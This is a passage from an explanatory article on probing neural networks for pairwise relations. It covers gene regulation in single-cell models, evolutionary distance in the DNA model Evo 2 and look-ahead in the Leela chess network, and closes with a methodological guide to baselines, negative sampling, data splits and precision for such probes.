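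Another of Kendiukhov's tests suggests that attention depends more on the properties of single genes than co-expression does. When Kendiukhov removed the part of each score that expression levels and similar features could predict, attention's AUC on TRRUST links fell from 0.66 to 0.54, while co-expression's fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. Elsewhere the paper reports that 97% of attention's signal survives such a correction, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. The version published in *BMC Genomics* in July 2026 has a more cautious title, which the evidence supports better. It states only that attention scores add no value over single-gene features for predicting the effects of a perturbation.

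### Looking for regulation in the gene vectors

Regulation might still be visible in the models' representations. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn* (Kendiukhov, 2026) investigated this by averaging scGPT's vector for each gene over many cells and examining how the genes were arranged. An AI agent proposed and ran 141 tests, including tests of whether regulators lie close to their targets or in the same cluster.

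About 40 tests gave results in the expected direction, and about 27 of these beat their main control. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest check, which required a result to beat every type of random comparison. With so many tests, a few would pass by luck, and the agent chose later tests based on earlier results.

A distance measure based on random walks between neighbouring genes improved the AUC for regulatory pairs by 0.017. When one of the controls limited the comparison to pairs of genes with similar co-expression, the improvement fell to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets, so much of what had looked like regulation was co-expression.

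The results that survived came mostly from immune tissue. Kendiukhov suggests that immune cells may have unusually distinct regulatory programs, and also that the databases cover them better. If better coverage is the reason, the weak results for lung tissue may be due more to the labels than to scGPT.

The most robust result, a 0.094 improvement in AUC, is hard to credit to scGPT alone because the classifier's inputs included TRRUST's own records of which genes share a regulator and whether the regulator activates or represses them. scGPT contributed by grouping the genes into clusters.

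Kendiukhov also found that scGPT and Geneformer arrange genes similarly, with a correlation of 0.75 between the distances in the two models, and takes this as strong evidence that the arrangement reflects real biology. It may well, but two models that had learned only co-expression should also arrange genes similarly.

### A count that does as well as a large model

If a model has learned mostly co-expression, counting co-expression directly should work about as well. Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, tested this against TranscriptFormer, a model trained on more than 100 million cells. For each transcription factor $t$ and gene $g$, they computed

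$$\text{PMI}(g,t) = \log \frac{P(g \mid t)}{P(g)}$$

Here $P(g)$ is the share of all cells in which $g$ is active, and $P(g \mid t)$ is the same share among cells where $t$ is highly active. If $g$ is active in 10% of all cells but 40% of those where $t$ is highly active, the ratio $P(g \mid t)/P(g)$ is 4. Souza and Mehta measured these shares in bone marrow cells and computed the same score from TranscriptFormer's predicted probabilities. They then looked up the resulting pairs in STRING, a database of protein interactions.

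| Pairs checked | Simple count: found in STRING | TranscriptFormer: found in STRING |
|---|---|---|
| All significant pairs | 63% | 63% |
| Top 25 genes per factor | 75% | 62% |
| Top 50 | 70% | 58% |
| Top 100 | 56% | 50% |

Each factor has at most 355 partners in STRING among roughly 20,000 genes, so both methods do far better than guessing. The simple count does at least as well as the model.

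The test covers only five transcription factors, however, and most are active mainly in dividing cells. Dividing cells switch on a large set of genes together, which makes these factors easy cases for a method based on co-expression. STRING also counts co-expression as one type of evidence, and an interaction between two proteins doesn't mean that one regulates the other's gene. The comparison therefore shows that TranscriptFormer adds little to co-expression on this benchmark, but not that either method finds regulatory links.

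### A network with known links

Simulated cells solve the problem of incomplete labels. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated 128 genes, each with ten randomly chosen regulators. They trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million simulated cells, then combined it with a second network and trained both to predict the effect of perturbing a gene.

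One study used an attribution method instead of a probe. The method works backwards through the network and divides each predicted expression level among the inputs. If gene A regulates gene B, A's normal expression level should receive a large share of the prediction for B.

The attributions recovered direct links between genes slightly but significantly better than chance. The baseline was 999 rewired networks in which each gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. But the attributions didn't show whether a link was activating or repressing, and they didn't match the total effect of a perturbation, which includes indirect effects.

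Attributing the model's prediction to the input that specifies the perturbed gene identified regulation about as well as looking at which genes the model predicted would change. Using the changes in the simulated data was much more accurate than either method, so the data contained far more information about regulation than these methods recovered from the model. The model also predicted only moderately well, and its average error across all genes was larger than that of a baseline that always predicted the same profile.

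Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then imitated the position of a real laboratory by revealing the links for only the six genes that changed most after each perturbation. The attributions easily beat two ordinary controls, random target genes and shuffled perturbations, but did not significantly beat the rewired networks. They had therefore identified genes that change a lot, but not which ones the perturbed gene directly regulates. The same confusion made variance a strong baseline in Kendiukhov's test, though here missing database labels can't explain it.

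### The tree of life in a DNA model

In the second case, the units are whole species. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs to predict the next letter of a sequence. In August 2025, Michael Pearce and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reported that distances between Evo 2's vectors for bacterial species match the species' distances in the evolutionary tree.

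An evolutionary tree resembles a parse tree, except that its branches have different lengths. A longer branch means that more mutations have accumulated, and the distance between two species is the total length of the path between them. To get one vector per species, the Goodfire researchers averaged layer 24's vectors over many stretches of the species' genome. They compared distances between more than 2,400 species in three ways:

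- **Raw vectors:** the angle between two species' vectors.
- **Along the manifold:** the species vectors may lie on a curved surface, or manifold, where a straight line between distant points is misleading. The researchers therefore linked each species to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path through these links.
- **Flat subspace:** a linear map, trained on the evolutionary tree, projects the vectors into a space where the angles should match the tree distances. This is a close relative of the structural probe.

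*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes an independent attempt to reproduce the results. The attempt used 2,458 bacterial species and took four and a half days with one graphics processor. The table gives the correlations with tree distance.

| Measure | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Along the manifold | 0.78 | 0.38 |
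| Flat subspace | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The reproduction also finds a relationship, but a much weaker one. The gap in the last row is more striking than it looks because Goodfire's 0.98 comes from whole branches of the tree held out of training, while the reproduction's 0.50 comes from its own training data, where scores are usually higher.

The reproduction's write-up suggests several causes, including an uneven choice of species and details that Goodfire did not specify. The two results already differ greatly in the first row, which compares raw vectors without a trained map or a network of neighbours, so the main cause is probably the choice of species or the way the vectors were computed. Without knowing which, it is hard to say how well the 0.98 would hold for other species.

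It is also unclear whether Evo 2 learned the tree purely as a by-product of predicting DNA. According to the reproduction, some training sequences carry a tag every 131,000 letters that gives the species' classification. The reproduction avoided these tags in its inputs because they would have revealed the answer. But Evo 2 was still trained on them, and they may have helped it associate DNA with particular groups of bacteria.

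### Could DNA composition explain the distances?

Species differ in the composition of their DNA. Some bacteria have far more of the letters G and C than others, and species also differ in which three-letter codes they use most often for the same amino acid. Close relatives tend to have similar composition. Composition helps predict the next letter, so training encourages a model to encode it. Averaging vectors over many parts of a genome removes most of what is specific to any one gene but preserves composition well. Evo 2 could therefore place related species close together without representing their ancestry.

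The reproduction lacks an obvious baseline, which is to count how often each short sequence of letters occurs in each species' DNA. With four-letter sequences, each species would get a vector of 256 frequencies. Training the same flat map on these vectors would show how much of the correlation can be explained by composition. Evo 2 might well beat this baseline, because distant relatives can have similar proportions of G and C, which makes composition an imperfect guide to ancestry.

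A high correlation can also hide errors in the tree. Suppose there are two distant groups of three species, A–B–C and D–E–F, and the probe gets the closest pair in each group wrong:

| Pair | True distance | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B, C | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D, E | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D, F | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| E, F | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Any pair from different groups | 2.0 | 2.0 |

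The correlation over all 15 pairs is 0.96 even though the branching inside both groups is wrong, because the nine pairs from different groups dominate it. Building a tree from the predicted distances and comparing its branches with the true ones would be a better test, as Hewitt and Manning did for sentences.

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a later article by Goodfire, makes a broader claim, that "the entire tree of life" lies on a complex manifold in a genomic model. But the comparison covered only bacteria, one of the three main branches of life. Correlations also can't show whether Evo 2 uses evolutionary distance when it predicts DNA.

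### Protein models and evolutionary trees

Protein models seem to do much worse at this. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* introduces a benchmark that tests whether models can reconstruct evolutionary trees and group sequences by their biological classification. Existing protein language models consistently failed to recover the trees, though they are good at filling in hidden amino acids and predicting contacts.

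This doesn't directly contradict Goodfire's result. A single protein has only a few hundred amino acids, so it provides much less evidence about ancestry than an average over many parts of a genome. We would also expect this difference if composition explains much of Evo 2's success, because composition is harder to estimate from a short sequence.

The same paper presents Phyla, a model that processes several sequences together and is trained on more than 3,000 evolutionary trees. It beat the next-best model by 13% on reconstructing trees and by 10% on grouping sequences. Because Phyla trains on trees directly, its lead doesn't show that a model can learn evolutionary trees by predicting sequences.

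Giving a model several related sequences may help even without such training. Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don’t reliably exploit it* examines MSA Pairformer, a protein model that takes a set of aligned, related sequences as input. Specific layers encode how closely the sequences are related, but the model doesn't reliably use this information.

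## Chess: linking the squares of present and future moves

Most of the studies so far show that a relation is readable, but few test whether the model uses it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did both in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which studied Leela Chess Zero (Leela), one of the strongest chess engines. The full engine uses a neural network to help it search through possible continuations. The researchers left out the search and studied only the policy network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. A similar network playing without search has reached a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs. They wanted to know whether such a network looks ahead or only recognises patterns in the current position.

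The network is a 15-layer transformer whose units are the 64 squares of the board. Its output is already a pairwise score. To score a move from one square to another, the last step computes a vector from each square's final representation and takes the dot product of the two. Training therefore encourages the network to store information about a move on the squares involved, and Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might do the same for future moves.

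### The puzzles

In one of the paper's examples, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The paper counts moves by both players, so the rook's move is the third. The relation links g6, the destination of the first move, to h4, the destination of the third. The network receives only the position before these moves.

The label makes sense only if there is one right continuation. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept those that met three conditions:

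- Leela gives each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%.
- A much weaker network gives each of those moves at most 10%, so the puzzle is probably hard to solve by simple rules of thumb.
- The weaker network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. (Both follow-up studies below put the weaker network's thresholds at 5% and 70%.) Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that Leela fails, since there are many wrong continuations and it would be unclear which to look for.

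After this selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of puzzles, up from 47% in the original set. These replies usually capture a sacrificed piece. Most effects were weaker when the two squares differed, so the findings apply best to sacrifices that Leela gets right.

### A probe shaped like an attention head

Jenner and colleagues based the probe's design on what they found in the network. They first tested all 360 attention heads for their influence on the chosen move, and one in layer 12, L12H12, stood out. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12's largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

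Let $t_1$ and $t_3$ be the landing squares of the first and third moves, and $h_i$ the representation of square $i$. The bilinear part of the head's score for this pair is the usual product of a query from $h_{t_1}$ and a key from $h_{t_3}$. They could have used this score directly to predict $t_3$, but training never optimised the head for that task. Instead, they trained a new probe of the same form, citing Hewitt and Liang's work on language probes. It predicts the third move in two steps. First, it scores every square $y$ as a possible landing square:

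$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left((U h_y)^T (V h_{t_1})\right)$$

The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. (The paper's formula also has a constant, which makes no difference if it is the same for every square.) With the landing square predicted, a second probe looks for the square $s_3$ where the move starts:

$$\Pr(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \text{softmax}_y\left((U' h_y)^T (V' h_{t_3})\right)$$

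In the example, the first step should pick h4 given g6, and the second should pick d4 given h4. The task resembles finding a word's head in a sentence, since the probe has to choose among all the squares on the board.

Each matrix maps 768 numbers to 32, the size Leela's attention heads use. Other sizes worked about equally well, so L12H12 mainly contributed the choice of squares to pair and the idea of multiplying their features. Leela's attention scores also include a term that depends on the whole board. The probe can find the future square without this term, using only the bilinear part.

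Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. On a randomly initialised copy of Leela, the same kind of probe reached 15%, compared with 1.6% for picking a square at random. The paper describes the 92% as accuracy on the third move, but in the plot it is accuracy on the landing square alone. Accuracy on the complete move can't be higher, because the second step can also fail.

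The gap of 77 points is good evidence that training made the future square easy to read, but it is less clear what the probe reads. By the end of layer 12, L12H12 has already copied information from the third move's square to the first move's square, so the probe may partly be matching that information with its copy. Leela might also rate the rook's move to h4 highly in the starting position, in which case the probe could be finding Leela's second choice for the current move. How often that second choice lands on the right square would be a useful extra baseline.

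### Changing a square and cutting a link

Erik Jenner said in episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024) that the probe result would be suggestive but very hard to interpret by itself. The stronger evidence comes from interventions.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues altered the board slightly by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that made Leela stop choosing the correct move but had little effect on the weaker network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing one square's representation at one layer with the one from the altered board.

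They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, replacing the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, they took whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's landing square and the altered square. Replacing that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to 37%. This is a demanding control because it uses the largest of 61 effects in each puzzle.

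The replacement changes everything the network stores about that square, not just a planned move. If the altered board has a black bishop guarding h4, for example, the new representation may only record that h4 is guarded. Even then, Leela's decision on whether to move a knight to g6 would depend on the state of h4, and the planned rook move is the obvious reason for h4 to matter.

Jenner and colleagues next intervened on the link between the squares itself, which the removal of dependency labels from BERT did not do. They set to zero the single attention entry in L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together usually had a much smaller effect.

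The result didn't hold for puzzles where the first and second moves landed on different squares. In those, removing the other 4,095 entries did more damage than removing the single one. L12H12 may therefore be specialised for sacrifices, or it may do something else in other positions.

A third experiment concerned what happens after the future move. Some of Leela's heads match the moves of a particular piece. A "knight head", for example, attends to squares a knight's move away. Using only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving that move's landing square through the heads for the piece that lands there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

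None of these interventions used the probe. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the direction found by the probe often made Leela play worse, but random changes did similar damage. The team also had no result in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela choose a different move. Leela clearly depends on the future square and on its link to the present one, but it may not depend on the particular features the probe uses. Jenner also said some puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering.

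In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a more targeted change in a newer Leela network, though they changed a relation on the current board. They broke the network's computations into many small features without training a probe on labels. One feature marks the squares that an enemy rook defends. In a position where the queen could give checkmate on h7, they added this relation by copying the feature's activation from a defended square to h7. The probability of the mating move fell from 29% to 9%, as expected if the network now treats h7 as defended, though this is only one position.

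### Fifth and seventh moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the probe to the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh in the paper's numbering). Accuracy was lower for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move it was only slightly better than on a random network.

Cruz takes the seventh move to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The labels may account for some of the decline. The selection required Leela to favour the first three moves of the correct line, but it did not have to favour the fifth or seventh. If the network represents a different continuation from that point, decoding it does not count as a correct prediction. There were also only about 2,200 seven-move puzzles.

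The probes could also read the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but replacing the squares where those moves land had little effect on Leela's choice. As with the phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, there is no clear sign that the network uses what the probes can read. Leela might still use the opponent's moves indirectly, in a way that changing one square at a time doesn't reveal.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a landing square and found that the mechanism varies with this pattern. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the player's next move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head stood out. In some longer puzzles, L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth or seventh move. It tended to matter for the same pattern of shared squares at different points in the sequence, which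 suggests that the mechanism isn't specific to the third move.

Cruz also looked for puzzles in which Leela gave similar odds to two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Damaging the future square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. Leela therefore seems to represent more than one continuation, at least when two are about equally likely, although the groups of puzzles were small (36 to 111 each).

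Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't show whether Leela plans or recognises patterns that span several moves. A network could learn from many games that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4, and mark both squares without working through the sequence. Such a pattern would still have to include the future square, so the probe and the interventions could give much the same results either way.

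### Correct moves that the final layer drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They applied the network's last step, which chooses the move, to the representations at each earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The same selection gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

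The bilinear probe found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Leela doesn't choose the right first move in the forgotten puzzles, so the researchers gave the probe that move's landing square. The result therefore shows that the network represents a good follow-up to the correct move, but not that it has found the whole line.

The interventions partly make up for this. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the future square had been shown to matter and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. The table shows how often removing attention entries from L12H12 made the correct move lose first place at that layer.

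| Entries removed | Correct move no longer on top |
|---|---|
| The link from the third move's square to the first's | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 others | 9.8% |
| The other entry with the most attention | 5.8% |

So look-ahead information supports the correct move in a good share of these puzzles, but Leela still plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues regard 29.9% as a lower bound, since the information can also take other paths through the network. The remaining puzzles may have a simpler explanation, because early layers tend to favour captures and 78% of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures. Some could therefore rank first without any look-ahead.

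In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have demoted it. The move that replaced it was usually quiet, although the correct move in most of the puzzles was a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that late layers generally favor safe play. When they shifted the representations in layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

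This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. On a general set of puzzles, the same shift also led Leela to solve 34% of those it had not solved at any layer, where there was no correct answer to restore. Sacrifices and attacks succeed more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so riskier play should improve the score whether or not Leela had replaced a correct move with a safer one.

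## How to build a pairwise probe for a new kind of model

Suppose a transformer forecasts traffic from 200 road sensors. It receives the last hour of speeds at every sensor and predicts the next hour, without access to a road map. A researcher wants to know whether it has learned which sensors are directly connected by road, meaning that a car can drive from one to the other without passing a third. In this network, 300 pairs are connected.

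Real forecasting models work on a similar scale. *Because Every Sensor Is Unique, so Is Every Pair* (Prabowo, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tests one on four Californian datasets, the smallest with 170 sensors and 277 links.

### Units, relations and labels

The natural unit is the sensor, but the model computes a new vector for each sensor every time it makes a forecast. Since roads rarely change, the researcher can average each sensor's vectors over many hours. Treating each hour as a separate example would give thousands of vectors per sensor but no additional roads, so a probe trained on Monday's vectors and tested on Tuesday's could score well by memorising the 300 connected pairs. For a temporary relation, such as a jam spreading from one sensor to another, averaging would remove the signal.

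If traffic runs both ways between two sensors, the relation is symmetric, and the probe should give the same score in either order. To find which sensor is upstream on a one-way motorway, the researcher needs a probe whose score changes when the sensors are swapped. A structural probe could instead predict the number of road links between two sensors.

The structural probe can represent any tree exactly, but road networks contain loops. Suppose three separate routes lead from A to B, each with one sensor in the middle. A and B are two links apart, so their squared distance should be 2. Each middle sensor should be at squared distance 1 from both, which puts it at squared distance ½ from the midpoint of A and B. The middle sensors should also be at squared distance 2 from one another. Two points that close to the midpoint can be that far apart only if they are on opposite sides of it. Three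 points can't all be opposite one another, so no set of vectors fits this network exactly.

The labels should come from a source independent of the model and its input, such as a road map. If the researcher labelled two sensors as connected whenever the speeds they recorded rose and fell together, a successful probe would only show that the vectors preserve the input. The model also shouldn't receive the labels as input. Prabowo and colleagues' model, G-SWaN, takes the road links as input, so finding them in its vectors would reveal little about what it learned from traffic. G-SWaN also learns its own table of links between sensors, which hardly overlaps with the road links (cosine similarity 0.02), perhaps because the model already receives those.

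The source's definition of a link is also worth checking. Prabowo and colleagues' smallest dataset has 1.6 links per sensor, while one from Los Angeles has 7.3, so a link probably means something different in each.

### Choosing negative examples

Negative pairs should come from the same network and the same hours as positive pairs, because otherwise the probe might succeed by distinguishing weekdays from weekends.

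Random pairs from the same network are still too easy as negatives, because connected sensors are usually closer together than random ones. The same problem arises with words, image patches and amino acids, so matching negatives on distance is a good general rule. For each connected pair, the researcher picks an unconnected pair about equally far apart, such as sensors on parallel streets or on opposite banks of a river. In text or proteins, distance is the number of positions between the units. In images, direction can matter as well. After *Objects as Addresses* matched negatives on both distance and direction, proximity alone did no better than chance.

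The researcher should match on straight-line distance rather than road distance. Directly connected sensors are close by road almost by definition, so matching on road distance would remove part of the relation itself.

Units also differ in how many links they have. A sensor with six links appears in six positive pairs, but in no more random negative pairs than other sensors do. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, measured how much this matters for methods that predict missing links in networks. They scored each pair by the product of the two nodes' link counts, $k_i k_j$, without considering whether the nodes were related. Across 90 networks, this score had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th among 26 methods.

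The bias grows with the inequality between nodes. If the numbers of links follow a log-normal distribution, and the two ends of a link are independent, Aiyappa and colleagues' formula simplifies to

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(\sigma)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\ln k$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is 0.5 when all nodes have equally many links and 0.84 when $\sigma = 1$. The bias should be fairly small for roads, since few sensors have many more connections than the average of three.

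To remove the bias, Aiyappa and colleagues drew negatives from a list in which a node with $k$ links appears $k$ times. The score based on $k_i k_j$ then fell to 0.54 and ranked last. Other rankings also changed, and one graph network rose from 14th to 2nd while another fell from 9th to 20th. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) also objects that random negatives are too easy. It derives negatives from each true pair, much as Liu and colleagues replaced a word's head with another word from the sentence, and selects difficult ones with several simple rules.

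### Choosing probes that test hypotheses

Each type of probe can detect a different kind of pattern, so comparing them gives some evidence of how the model stores the relation.

| Probe | Score for sensors $x$ and $y$ | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $u \cdot x + u \cdot y + c$ | Sensors that tend to have many connections |
| Distance | $c - \|B(x-y)\|^2$ | Sensors whose vectors agree in certain directions |
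| Bilinear | $x^T W y + c$, with $W$ symmetric | Sensors whose features go together, alike or not |

The bilinear probe may seem to make the distance probe unnecessary, but it can fail where the distance probe succeeds. Suppose each vector holds a single number, the sensor's position along one road, from 1 to 10. Connected sensors are one apart, so $(x-y)^2$ is 1 for them and at least 4 for all other pairs. The bilinear probe only has the product $xy$. This is 2 for the connected sensors 1 and 2, 3 for the unconnected sensors 1 and 3, and 6 for the connected sensors 2 and 3, so no threshold works. (Adding terms for $x^2$ and $y^2$ would solve the problem.)

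The probe also has to be small enough for the data. If the traffic model's vectors have 256 numbers, the vectors of 200 sensors will almost certainly be linearly independent. Then for any table of pair scores, including one for an imaginary road map, some $W$ reproduces it. Reducing the vectors to their 20 main directions leaves a symmetric bilinear probe with 210 weights, which is more reasonable for 300 connected pairs.

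Similarity scores without a trained matrix are a useful baseline. Li and colleagues found that their bilinear probe did better on image patches than cosine similarity, the dot product or the next layer's attention score. But their printed formulas put a minus sign before each similarity and train only a threshold, so more similar patches would count as *less* likely to share an object. If their code did the same, the comparison was unfair. Learning the sign and scale along with the threshold avoids this problem.

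The size of an effect can also depend on the probe. For example, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* found that probability in DINOv3 dropped with distance by 0.19 when measured with a bilinear probe and by 0.44 with a small neural network. A result that holds for several probes is therefore more convincing, but its exact size may not mean much.

### Baselines

| Baseline | In the traffic example | If it matches the probe |
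|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Always "not connected" | The probe found nothing, or accuracy is the wrong measure |
| One unit alone | A prediction from a single sensor's vector | The probe learned which sensors have many connections, not which pairs are connected |
| Distance alone | Straight-line distance | The vectors may encode only location |
| Raw input | Past speeds at both sensors, including correlations with a time lag | The relation was already easy to read before the model processed the data |
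| Untrained network | The same model with random weights | The input and architecture explain the score, not training |
| Random labels | An imaginary road map | The probe can memorise, so its score on familiar sensors is weak evidence |

Distance is a serious alternative explanation here, because a forecasting model may well encode where its sensors are. Prabowo and colleagues used linear regression to predict the coordinates of 325 sensors from G-SWaN's learned sensor vectors. The regression explained 40% of the variation, or 99.6% when they replaced the vectors with their sines, cosines and tangents. They conclude that the vectors contain spatial information, but they report no test on held-out sensors and no comparison with random vectors. With $n$ sensors, $k$ random inputs explain $k/(n-1)$ of the variation on average, so 130 random inputs would explain about 40% here without containing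 any spatial information. Using sines, cosines and tangents also triples the number of inputs, which may account for much of the improvement.

Research on predicting which proteins bind to each other shows how much the one-unit baseline can matter. These programs start from amino-acid sequences rather than a model's vectors, but they have the same pairwise form as a probe. Eid, Elmarakeby and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology*, took seven such programs and replaced every protein's sequence with a random one. The AUC changed by at most 0.01 on average. They then scored pairs without any sequences, using only how often proteins A and B had appeared in positive ($+$) and negative ($-$) training pairs:

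$$\frac{A^+ + B^+}{A^+ + B^+ + A^- + B^-}$$

If A appeared in 8 positive and 2 negative pairs, and B in 6 positive and 4 negative ones, the score is the positive share, 14/20, or 0.7. This formula came within 0.06 of the best program's AUC on all three datasets. When Eid and colleagues gave each protein equally many positive and negative examples, programs given random sequences fell to about 0.5. Single-gene baselines revealed a similar weakness in attention scores for gene regulation.

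A random-label control can preserve these counts. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) randomly rewired the links in the training data while keeping each protein's expected number of links, then tested the trained programs on real links. Accuracy still reached 97%. In one dataset, about 86.5% of test pairs included a protein that had appeared almost only in positive or almost only in negative training pairs. A program that got those pairs right and guessed the rest would score about 93% (86.5% plus half of 13.5%).

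This control trains a probe on a false map and tests it on the true one to measure how much of the score doesn't depend on the real connections. It differs from selectivity, which concerns how well a probe can memorise.

### Splitting the pairs

Splitting the pairs at random puts nearly every unit in both the training and test sets. With 80% of the sensor pairs in training, each sensor appears in about 159 training pairs. For this reason, *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* (Park and Marcotte, 2012) separates test pairs by whether both, one or neither of their proteins appeared in training.

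The table gives their results for human proteins. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* lists the AUCs, which are for the program that did best on familiar proteins. For the last column, Park and Marcotte rebuilt the data so that programs could not benefit from how often each protein appeared in positive and negative pairs.

| Proteins seen in training | Share of a random test set | Share of all human protein pairs | AUC | AUC on rebuilt data |
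|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | over 99% | 19.2% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| One | under 1% | 49.2% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Neither | under 1% | 31.6% | 0.58 | 0.57 |

A random test set almost exclusively measures performance on pairs of familiar proteins, although these make up less than a fifth of all human pairs. Based on the rebuilt data, the drop from 0.85 to 0.60 seems to be mostly the loss of a shortcut rather than of real knowledge about binding. Park and Marcotte recommend reporting the three scores separately.

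Dunham and Ganapathiraju (2021), in *Benchmark Evaluation of Protein–Protein Interaction Prediction Algorithms*, showed that a model can score well by memorising alone. They gave a neural network 500 random numbers for each protein and compared it with 36 published methods. With random splits, it tied for third place in accuracy, at 85%. On proteins kept out of training, its accuracy fell to 51%.

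For the traffic model, suppose the researcher randomly sets aside 60 of the 200 sensors for testing. This gives 9,730 pairs of training sensors, 8,400 mixed pairs and 1,770 pairs of test sensors. Only about 27 of the 300 connections would be between two test sensors, which is too few for a precise score, so it helps to repeat the split with different sensors.

Setting aside a whole district is better still, because most of its roads stay within the test set. It also reduces leakage between neighbours. A randomly chosen test sensor may sit between two training sensors with almost identical traffic, so the probe can treat it as a copy of them. Similar proteins cause the same problem. When Bernett and colleagues also kept similar sequences out of the test data, every program scored at or near chance. The benchmark they built this way still had some overlap. An *Addendum* on DataSAIL, a program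 for splitting data, reports a leakage score of 0.36 for the benchmark, compared with 0.05 for DataSAIL's own split.

The researcher also needs a validation set for choosing the layer and the size of the probe, since the best of many layers will score well partly by luck. Such a choice can carry over to new data. In *Objects as Addresses*, attention heads ranked nearly the same on a second image collection, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98.

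### When the relation is rare

The 200 sensors form $200 \times 199 / 2 = 19{,}900$ pairs, of which 300 are connected and 19,600 are not. Suppose the probe is right about 95% of each kind:

| | Probe's answer: connected | Probe's answer: not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | 285 | 15 |
| Not connected | 980 | 18,620 |

Only 285 of the 1,265 positive answers are correct, which is 23%. The probe's overall accuracy of 95% is even lower than the 98.5% from always answering "not connected". In general, if a share $\pi$ of pairs is connected, and the probe accepts a share $h$ of connected pairs and a share $f$ of unconnected ones, the share of its positive answers that are correct is

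$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

To reach 90% precision while still finding 285 connections, the probe could wrongly flag only about 32 unconnected pairs, or 0.16% of them.

If the researcher measured the 95% on distance-matched negative pairs, the probe may do much better on sensors at opposite ends of the city, and 23% would be too pessimistic. The researcher therefore needs a test on distance-matched pairs, to see whether the probe detects more than distance, and a test on all pairs, to see how reliable its road map would be.

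AUC suits the matched test because it doesn't depend on how common the relation is. For the same reason, it can mislead when the probe is applied to all pairs, where the relation may be rare. The most accurate program in Dunham and Ganapathiraju's comparison had an AUC of 0.93, but its average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 12% when only 0.3% of the test pairs were known to bind. For unseen proteins, its average precision was 1.7%, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

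Average precision is therefore a better measure across all sensor pairs, as is precision together with recall, the share of connections found. The precision of the 300 highest-scoring pairs is easy to interpret. Margins of error should come from resampling sensors rather than pairs, because each sensor belongs to 199 pairs, whose errors are likely to be related.

### Planning an intervention

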